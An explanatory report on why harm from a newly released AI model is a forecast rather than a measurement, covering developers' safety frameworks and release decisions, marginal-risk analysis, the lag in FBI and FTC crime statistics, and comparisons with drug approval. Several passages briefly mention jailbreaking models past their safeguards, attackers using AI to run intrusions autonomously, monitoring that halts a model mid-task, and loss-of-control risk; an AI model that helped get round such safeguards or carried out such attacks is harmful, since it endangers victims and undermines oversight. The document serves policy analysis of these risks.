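# Why harm from a new AI model is hypothetical at the moment of release, even for fraud and cybercrime

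## What a release decision is, and why some harms are called measured and others speculative

A release decision is the choice a company makes, each time it finishes a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, about whether to make the model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. A model here means a trained system such as the ones behind ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, or Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that limit misuse. People who argue over release often sort the possible harms into two groups. They call fraud and cybercrime measured, because police forces and banks have counted victims and losses for years. They call an AI-assisted biological attack, or a loss of human control over an AI system, speculative, because no such catastrophe has happened. But the crime figures cannot include harm from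 the new model, because the public has not yet used it.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developer usually decides whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe harm and guards against it. Under this policy, staff run automated tests on every major new model before deployment and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a defined level of skill at something dangerous. The group can also ask for slower, more expensive tests, such as probing by human experts or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed the threshold that OpenAI labels High, the company also prepares a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come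 about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

Anthropic has similar papers under other names. Its safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to regular Risk Reports on its models. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must also explain publicly how that model changes the last report's analysis. It can do this in the system card, the public document of test results that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. The company gave that model only to selected partners because of its hacking skill. According to a footnote in the card, the scaling policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back, and the company did so on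 its own judgment. The formal documents therefore inform a release decision but don't necessarily settle it.

A developer deciding on a release has more options than yes and no, and OpenAI used several of them on one model in the summer of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. It slowed work on Astra until it had suitable safeguards, and a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI had volunteered its plans for a delay to the administration. By September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and that stronger safeguards had reduced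 the risk enough for release. It had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and added monitoring that can halt the model in the middle of a task.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) presented the model as the company's first at the Critical level. OpenAI used staged access, which means giving a model to a small group first and widening access later. Selected organisations had Astra at once and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), while OpenAI reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers. In the 27 days between the first warning and the release, OpenAI learned a good deal about Astra from tests and expert assessments, but there were no crime statistics on the model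 to learn from.

A delay can also cover a whole line of models. In November 2026 Anthropic paused general release, the kind open to anyone who signs up or pays, for all its new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that whether somebody can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. If that is right, the harm to forecast is always that of a model released to certain people under certain conditions, and the decision-maker is choosing those conditions while forecasting their effect.

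One release option, publishing a model's weights, is irreversible. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can use them to run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developer of a closed model can, at least in theory, restrict or block access when misuse comes to light. A developer that has published the weights cannot revoke the copies, and by default it does not see what people do with them.

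Governments sometimes intervene as well. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary early government access to the most powerful models, the Miami Herald reported. Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models that were already on the market, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated reason was again a possible harm, as officials feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their built-in safeguards, Fortune (2026) explained. The ban would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access for everybody. At the end of June the government relented. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned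 only to American organisations with federal approval, Newsday reported.

### Amplified harm, novel harm and the baseline

An amplified harm is one that existed before AI and that AI may make more frequent, cheaper to commit or worse. Fraud is the usual example, because a swindler who used to write to victims one at a time can have a model write to thousands, each in the victim's own language. A novel harm is one of a kind or scale that has not yet occurred and that AI might make possible, such as an epidemic from a pathogen designed with a model's help. OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction with its two capability thresholds. Its announcement *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the level that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the level that could open unprecedented ones.

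A single capability can lead to both measured and speculative harms. Criminals have long broken into computers through flaws in software. A model that finds such flaws automatically lets them do more of the same, and OpenAI's framework describes the risk at the High level of cyber capability as a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. At the Critical level, the same skill extends to finding flaws unknown even to the software's makers, in many well-defended systems, and turning them into working attacks without human guidance. OpenAI writes that this could lead to catastrophe, with a single actor able to break into military or industrial systems. Defenders want the skill too, so that they can repair the flaws before attackers use them. Safeguards can separate these uses to some extent, as OpenAI tried to do when it kept Astra's most advanced security functions for testers, but whoever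 releases the model has to forecast the ordinary crime and the unprecedented attack together.

The boundary is also blurred because fraud would become a novel harm if it grew to an unprecedented scale.

For either sort of harm, the quantity that matters to a release decision is the new model's marginal effect. This is the level of harm expected if the developer releases the model, minus the baseline, which is the level expected if it doesn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country recorded 100,000 frauds this year. Fraud is growing anyway, and criminals already have older models, so analysts expect 110,000 next year without the new model and 114,000 with it. The marginal effect is 4,000 frauds, not the 14,000 rise since this year. Only the 100,000 is a count of recorded frauds, and the marginal effect is the difference between two forecasts.

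The same subtraction works for a harm that has never happened. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack with an engineered pathogen is 1 in 10,000 without the new model and 2 in 10,000 with it, and that such an attack would kill a million people. The marginal effect is an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year, or 100 expected deaths a year. The arithmetic is no harder than for fraud, but even the risk without the model has to be estimated, because there are no past attacks to count.

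The marginal effect of a release depends on the baseline. If a competitor is about to release an equally capable model, the fraud baseline might rise to 113,000, and the marginal effect of releasing this one would shrink to 1,000. OpenAI allows for something similar. It may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it confirms the facts, announces the change, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor. But for its biological threshold, OpenAI uses a fixed baseline and asks how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. A High rating therefore doesn't estimate the marginal effect of a particular release, since a model can rate High while adding almost nothing to what last year's model offered. One argument for the fixed date is that if each release is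 compared only with the one before, many small steps can each look harmless and still add up to a large one.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse that people had attributed to models with published weights, from biological weapons to scams. For each, they looked for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk the models added beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. In most cases, the existing research did not clearly establish how much risk the models added. Scams were among the seven, so a long record of victims alone had not been enough to settle the question.

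### Two meanings of "measurable"

Those who call fraud a measured harm mean that harm statistics exist: somebody has counted crimes, victims or losses that have already happened. In safety frameworks the word has another sense. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
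- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be severe, which for OpenAI means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator using the tools of about 2021, without frontier AI.
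- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is felt at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

"Measurable" in this list requires a capability evaluation, which is a test before release of what a model can do or help a person do, but it does not require any victims. For example, OpenAI judges whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by testing it on the sensitive knowledge needed at five stages, from the first idea through acquiring materials to releasing the agent. Staff can run this test before anyone outside the company has used the model. OpenAI notes that experience with earlier releases matters, but that a net-new risk may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized".

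These criteria date from April 2025 and were still in force when OpenAI judged Astra. In May 2026 the company added a companion document for Californian and European law, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to develop the framework further, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

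Under these criteria, help with a biological attack is officially measurable, even though it is the usual example of a speculative harm, because biological and chemical capability is a Tracked Category. Fraud is not a Tracked Category. OpenAI does not explain why, but the criteria suggest two reasons. Fraudsters were already effective with the tools of 2021, and the losses they cause build up over many small cases, which gives banks and police some time to respond. Cyberattack is measurable in both senses, because there is a record of past crime and a set of tests.

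Nuclear weapons are the reverse of the biological case. Historians can count the people killed by the atomic bombs in 1945, but OpenAI keeps nuclear capability on a secondary list, for research, partly because nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting. Some harms that people call speculative also lack good tests. OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes the company's risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

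Some critics think a harm should not have to be testable before the framework covers it. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that the framework covers only specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The secondary list partly addresses this objection, since it includes dangers that OpenAI cannot yet test rigorously, but it cannot include a danger that nobody has thought of.

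In either sense of "measured", the person deciding on a release has no measurement of the harm the new model will cause. Harm statistics record real losses, but from a time when criminals had other models or none. A capability evaluation tests the new model, but it produces a score, and someone still has to estimate the number of victims from that score, using assumptions about who will use the model, what they will attempt and which safeguards will stop them. If no model has harm data before its release, what does it mean to call one of its harms measured?

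## Three views of the contrast

People who argue about AI risk take three views of the contrast between measured and hypothetical harm. Some hold that a harm with counted victims, a known mechanism and a trend that can be checked deserves more weight than a harm nobody has ever seen. Others reply that nobody has measured any harm from an unreleased model, so the contrast should not affect a release decision. An intermediate view is that every forecast of harm is an inference, but some inferences go much further beyond the data than others. Few authors hold only one of these views, and one paper that seems to take the first also treats fraud quite critically.

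### Counted harms deserve more weight

The case begins with how much people already know about ordinary crime. In a phishing scam, a criminal sends a message that appears to come from a bank or a colleague, the victim hands over a password or money, and the money moves through other accounts until it disappears. Most of these steps leave traces, and people have built defences at most of them. Anyone who predicts that a new model will increase phishing can say which step it will make easier, and a year or two later others can check the figures to see whether phishing went up, whereas a prediction that AI will wipe out humanity can't be checked this way.

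Kapoor and colleagues turned this attitude into a procedure for their 2024 review of misuse. They designed it for models with published weights, though they suggest that it can also guide the analysis of more capable models. It has six steps, which for phishing would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat. Unskilled fraudsters might have a model write emails that look personal.
2. Describe the existing risk. How much phishing is there already, and what does it cost?
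3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A filter that catches scam emails may catch them whether a person or a model wrote them, in which case the model adds little.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how quickly criminals will take them up.

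The last two steps require forecasts, so Kapoor and colleagues accept that an analyst can assess a risk in advance. They want the baseline and the assumptions written down so that others can dispute them. They also allow a hypothetical baseline, such as a more restricted release of the same model, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing among release options.

They then applied the six steps to seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six of them, including the one on fraud. That 2023 study, by Hazell, covered spear-phishing, meaning scam emails tailored to the recipient. It described the threat clearly and gave examples of successful scams, but did not analyze whether a model's emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems. Seger and co-authors had written about malware without discussing how common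 such attacks already were or giving evidence that open models had contributed to any. A study of pandemic pathogens by Gopal and co-authors did not compare what a would-be terrorist could learn from a model with what the internet already offered. A record of past victims completes only step 2, so anyone who wants to give fraud more weight because of its statistics still has to complete the other five steps.

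Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it considerable for fake sexual imagery of real people who have not consented to it, because users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, the software ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and real incidents had already shown the harm. They judged it low for the automatic detection of software flaws, because attackers had used tools for this for years and defenders had better access to the systems in question. Although cyberattack has a long statistical record, the low estimate still depended on a guess that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That may have been reasonable in February 2024, but anybody repeating the exercise after Claude Mythos Preview and Astra would have to justify it again.

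The procedure's designers acknowledge that it covers only known risks and has no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. In a footnote, they exclude AI takeover as speculative. Mowshowitz found a similar gap in OpenAI's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores that framework at 0% for identifying unknown risks because the framework sets out no procedure for finding them before a release.

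In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two of the researchers behind the procedure, give a longer defence of the low weight they assign to extinction. They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

The most common way to estimate a risk is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. A different dataset might change the estimate by, say, 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as extinct animals or the industrial revolution, but neither is relevant to the chance that somebody builds a superintelligent system and loses control of it.

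A good theory can make up for missing precedents. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe. But scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency depends on energy, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and governance.

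That leaves personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. The gap was wider away from the medians, with a quarter of the AI experts saying 12% or more and a quarter of the forecasters giving figures no more than a hundredth of that.

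Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that the best record on other questions doesn't show whom to trust on rare risks. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event and reports it. A second also knows the truth but never reports less than 1%, and so exaggerates every rarer risk, some of them enormously. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred falls below 1%. On those events the second forecaster loses roughly a hundredth of a point on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. The average gap over all events is therefore about 0.0001 points, while individual scores vary by about 0.3. Telling the two forecasters apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts, or about a trillion with the Brier score, another common measure.

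A 1% chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. Nobody can check which estimate is closer to the truth, yet the choice between them would determine how far a government ranks preventing extinction above everything else on its agenda. Narayanan and Kapoor see a resemblance to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God if there is even the slightest chance that God exists, because the possible loss is infinite.

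Fraud forecasts are easier to check, though less so than they seem, because people can check the predicted total but not the model's marginal effect. In the earlier example, an invented country expects 110,000 frauds next year without the new model and 114,000 with it. If the company releases the model, statisticians will eventually publish a total that people can compare with the 114,000. But the year without the model will never happen, so nobody can check the 110,000 or the difference of 4,000.

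The argument about extinction also applies only partly to a model release. Narayanan and Kapoor direct it at governments, which they say should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They allow that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and a developer deciding on a release is usually one of those. They also accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark results or economic effects, where a forecaster can build up a meaningful record. Extinction is a much stranger event than a biological attack that kills a few hundred people. A reader commenting under the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary if the forecasts are so unreliable.

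### Every harm is a forecast at release

In politics, people who prefer counted harms often demand evidence before regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, he said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks relative to existing computer systems, and complained that the discussion was still largely hypothetical.

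Casper and colleagues accept the value of evidence but argue that the evidence available at any time is lopsided, partly because researchers study what they can measure. A policy that waits for evidence will therefore systematically neglect some problems. For instance, a developer can fairly easily spot and train away a model's openly hostile statements about a social group, but subtler prejudices in its word choice persist and are harder to find.

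Lack of precedent is another reason. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Nine successful flights are weak evidence of safety. If each launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 39% of the time. A run of AI releases without a catastrophe calls for even more caution, because each new model differs from the last more than one shuttle flight differs from another.

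*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier wording in which the risk of waiting is more severe, because a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm.

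Developers have already faced the dilemma over biological weapons. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The developers had no evidence of an attack, or even firm evidence that the models could provide this help.

Bengio and colleagues describe documented cases of fraud in which criminals cloned voices or faked videos to make executives and worried relatives send money. But most of the evidence on AI-generated content comes from databases of reported incidents rather than systematic measurement, and victims and institutions often don't report incidents out of embarrassment. Bengio and colleagues therefore find it difficult to assess how much AI increases the overall risk. Elsewhere they list AI-generated media and cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence.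 The two statements are compatible if the robust evidence shows only that the harm occurs. A release decision raises the separate question of how much of that harm AI causes.

From this material one can build an argument about releases:

1. A release decision should turn on the new model's marginal effect on harm.
2. When the developer decides, nobody has data on that effect, because the release has not happened.
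3. Existing harm statistics come from a time of earlier models, earlier safeguards and earlier defences.
4. So whoever decides must infer every harm from the new model, fraud as much as biological attack.

None of these authors states the argument in exactly this form. Casper and colleagues come closest, writing in a footnote that forecasting marginal risks "will always be speculative to some degree".

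The first premise is the easiest for an opponent to reject. A company might refuse to supply a tool to swindlers who could get an equally good one elsewhere, because it does not want to take part in the crime. That reason does not depend on marginal effects. But Kapoor and colleagues share the premise, so people who prefer counted harms for the reasons they give cannot object to it here.

The second premise needs a small qualification, because staged access lets a developer collect some experience of a model before general release. But the early users are selected organisations, often security firms, and do not include the people most likely to commit fraud with the model. The developer can still only forecast how ordinary criminals will use it.

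The third premise is close to true by definition, but it doesn't establish how much has changed since the figures were collected. If criminals' tools and banks' defences had hardly changed, old figures would be nearly as useful as new ones.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Being hypothetical is not enough reason to dismiss a biological attack, since additional fraud from the new model is hypothetical too. Anyone who wants to give the biological attack less weight needs another reason, perhaps that it is unlikely, or that the path from the model to the harm is long and poorly understood.

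### The inferences differ in how far they reach

The four statements are only about whether anyone has direct data, so they don't imply that all the harms are equally speculative. That would follow only if all inferences made without direct data were equally good, and in everyday life they plainly aren't. Nobody has data on tomorrow's coin tosses or next year's car accidents, but everybody expects about half the tosses to land heads, and insurers price the accidents well enough to stay in business.

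People on both sides concede as much in passing. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the lack of a reference class for AI extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind". They describe a spectrum that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitical events such as a country leaving the euro, with extinction by AI far beyond those. An event's place on the spectrum depends on how closely the process behind it resembles the process behind past cases. From the other side, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on emerging risks uneven, with empirical findings for some risks and only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for others. Even Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems, but they argue that it is no reason to postpone rules that produce evidence, such as a duty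 to register models, assess risks and report incidents.

On this third view, the quality of a forecast does not depend directly on whether the harm has happened before. The asteroid example shows that an unprecedented event can have a respectable estimate when there are good data on smaller events and a sound theory to connect them. Phishing is a familiar crime, but as of 2024 nobody had established what models added to it. The labels "measured" and "speculative" are therefore a rough guide at best to the quality of a forecast.

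When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, the benefit to future patients is a forecast, typically based on trials in which doctors gave the same drug to similar people and compared them with people who did not get it. The difference between the two groups measures the drug's marginal effect in that sample. Few people would call the benefit speculative just because the future patients have not taken the drug yet.

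Trials are much weaker on safety. Most pivotal trials, the main basis for approval, enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A trial of 1,000 people would have roughly a 90% chance of missing a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000, and almost any six-month trial would miss one that takes years to develop.

In a 2017 study, Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reported that 32% of the products had a new safety event after approval, over a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an FDA label), 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals from the market for safety reasons. Half of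 the affected products went more than 4.2 years before their first event. Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* quotes Downing on the "residual uncertainty" about risks and benefits at the time of approval. Problems serious enough for an official alert were common, but the FDA's original decision to approve a product usually stood.

The FDA also treats some inferences as weaker than others. For serious diseases, it can grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate marker, such as a shrinking tumour, in place of a benefit patients care about, such as living longer. The agency must then also infer the benefit from the marker, and it requires further studies to confirm that benefit. By contrast, *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* counts 37 of 110 new drugs and biological medicines approved from 2009 to 2012 for which the FDA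 neither required new clinical studies after approval nor obtained a commitment to run them.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, or 69%, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. This 69% is not comparable to Downing's 32%, because Mooghali's team also counted ordinary new warnings on the label, which made up most of the actions, and had no comparison group of cancer drugs with traditional approval. The FDA took later safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, and on 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active surveillance may help to detect harm, but the FDA may also have asked for safety analyses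 where it already suspected trouble.

A developer about to release an AI model has no controlled trial of its effect on crime. Nobody can give the model to one random group of fraudsters, withhold it from another and count the victims. Someone forecasting fraud from a new model is more like a doctor judging a new painkiller from laboratory tests and the overdose records of older painkillers. Those records show who tends to come to harm, how, and roughly how often. But they concern other drugs, and the doctor still has to argue that the new one will behave like them.

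Forecasters of a catastrophic biological attack have the laboratory tests but no comparable record of harm from older products. They have to estimate how many people would try, how far the model would get them, what else would stop them, and how many people would die if nothing did. Each estimate may be weak, and an error in one multiplies through the rest. This is the best reason to think that the fraud forecast extrapolates less from its evidence.

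Crime also differs from medicine because fraudsters, unlike a patient's body, deliberately adapt. They change their methods when a new tool appears or a bank closes a loophole, so the relation between a model's abilities and the damage done can shift after the release. This makes both forecasts less reliable. Kapoor and colleagues allow for the shift in their last two steps, but those steps do not make it predictable.

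A defender of the second view can reply that the fraud forecast is better only as long as the new model resembles the old ones. If a release brings a sudden leap in ability, the crime figures will look as solid as before but be a much weaker guide to what happens next. A forecaster with no figures would at least know to be worried. This reply has some force, but it supports checking how similar successive models are rather than discarding the figures.

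The third view also has a weakness, because "a matter of degree" can describe a difference of almost any size. If the fraud forecast is only slightly better than the biological one, people who call every harm hypothetical are right for practical purposes. But if the gap is as wide as the one between forecasting car insurance claims and forecasting human extinction, people who favour counted harms are right about nearly everything except calling the harm from a new model "measured".

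The size of the gap depends on the answers to five questions. How old are the crime figures when a company releases a model, and how many generations of models have come out since the crimes took place? How well do earlier models predict the next one? What do pre-release tests, which unlike the crime figures are at least about the new model, show about fraud, cyberattack and biological harm? How much does a known level of crime narrow the forecast of what the release will add? And how much can people learn and correct after a release before the damage is done?

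## How old the crime figures are when a model is released

Before a crime involving a new model appears in the statistics, a criminal has to start using the model and commit the crime, the victim has to notice and report it, and an agency has to compile the reports and publish a total. Nobody seems to have timed this whole process for any AI model, but there are figures for parts of it.

### From release to published figure

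Uptake is the hardest stage to time, and much of the evidence comes from developers, who can see how people abuse their models. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to attack computer systems autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was using this method. The method therefore spread within ten months. A new model may spread faster, because a criminal who already has the software in place can presumably switch to a better model in a day.

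The crime itself can take hours or months. In one break-in at a software company, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to leak it, went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Cryptocurrency investment fraud is much slower. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes how the fraudster makes contact by text message or on a dating app, moves the conversation elsewhere and shows the victim invented profits on a fake trading platform. The victim pays in more and more, and often discovers the fraud only when trying to withdraw money.

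Some victims take a long time to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. In 2025 intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a computer system before anyone detected them, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans got themselves hired as remote IT workers. One kind of malicious software that spies install on network equipment stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so they could no longer find out how the intruders had got in.

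Fraud victims can be just as slow to notice the crime. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them did not know about the fraud. Agents were looking for frauds in progress, so the share of all victims who are unaware is probably lower.

It is unclear how long victims typically wait before they report a crime, and many never do. An official of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, acknowledged in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones. Companies also withhold information. Victims of ransomware, which locks up a computer system until the owner pays, reported losses of only $32 million to the FBI in 2025. Some gave no figure, and the total generally leaves out lost business and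 the cost of repairs.

The agencies then take a few months to compile and publish the reports. FBI analysts review complaints, assign each a type of crime and remove duplicate losses as far as they can, while the FTC combines reports from nearly 180 sources. The FBI published its figures for 2025 on April 6, 2026, 96 days after the year ended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The FTC was slightly quicker, and on March 25 one of its officials told a congressional committee that consumers had submitted 3 million fraud reports with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). More detailed work followed in April, such as the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), which compares 2025 with 2020. *The Scam Economy*,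 a report on the full cost by campaigners at the Consumer Federation of America (2026), came out on July 28.

Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes crime figures for England and Wales every quarter, about four months after the period they cover. Its main source for fraud is a survey, which includes crimes that nobody reported to the police. Each estimate combines a year of interviews, and interviewers ask people about the previous twelve months, so some of the crimes are more than two years old when the estimate is published.

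### The FBI's figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has collected complaints from the public since 2000. In 2025 it received just over a million, with losses of $20.877 billion. Its annual report for that year was the first with a section on AI, which covered 22,364 complaints (about 2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (about 4%).

Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise, in which the fraudster poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a transfer, accounted for $30 million, and romance and similar scams for $19 million. The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, although iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as confirmed AI-assisted fraud. The label does not establish that the criminal used AI, or which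 model, and it misses victims who never suspected AI was involved.

When the report came out, these complaints, made between early January and late December 2025, were from a little over three months to fifteen months old. The average was nine months if they arrived evenly through the year. By early December 2026 that average had reached seventeen months, and the report was still the latest annual one. The crimes are older than the complaints, because the FBI counts a complaint in the year it arrives, even if the fraud began long before.

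On April 7, the day after the FBI published its figures, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. None of the models in the following table was available to the public in 2025, so their release cannot have caused any crime in the FBI's figures. The last column gives the time from mid-2025 to each model's release.

| Model | Date | Access | Average age of the FBI's 2025 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
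| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026 | Selected partners | 9 months |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | On the market by June 12, 2026 | Fable for the public, Mythos for selected organisations | About 11 months |
| Astra | September 3, 2026 | Selected organisations, then paying users | 14 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | Fable for the public, Mythos for approved organisations | 16 months |

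Several other models came out during the year, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The date in the last row is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. So even perfect statistics on Fable would be an uncertain guide to Mythos, although both came out on the same day.

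The next annual report will help only a little, because it will cover 2026. Astra was available for only the last four months of that year, so most of the complaints will date from before its release. If the FBI keeps to its timetable, it will publish those figures in April 2027. Figures for 2027, the first full calendar year with Astra on the market, would appear around April 2028, some nineteen months after OpenAI released the model.

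This delay may not matter much for the overall total. Losses rose by 26% from 2024 to 2025, so someone who used the 2024 total as an estimate for 2025 would have been about a fifth too low, and could have reduced the error by allowing for the trend. Figures for individual crimes are less steady. Losses to people impersonating government officials almost doubled in the same year, from $406 million to $798 million, while complaints about phishing fell slightly. Nobody can calculate a trend for AI-related complaints, because the FBI did not record them as a category in 2023 or 2024. The FBI warned the public in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI for financial fraud, sixteen months before it published a count of AI-related complaints.

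The delay matters more when criminals change their methods quickly. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and technical failures. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. The two accounts aren't directly comparable, because Mandiant was describing its investigations as a whole and Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Still, it would have been unwise in September 2026 to assume that Mandiant's description of 2025 was up to date.

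### Faster evidence from a developer

Official statistics are slow, but a developer can see some misuse while it is happening, without waiting for a victim to notice. Anthropic's September report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the most recent cases were only weeks old when it was published. The report's cases include espionage, extortion, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and biological research that could be misused.

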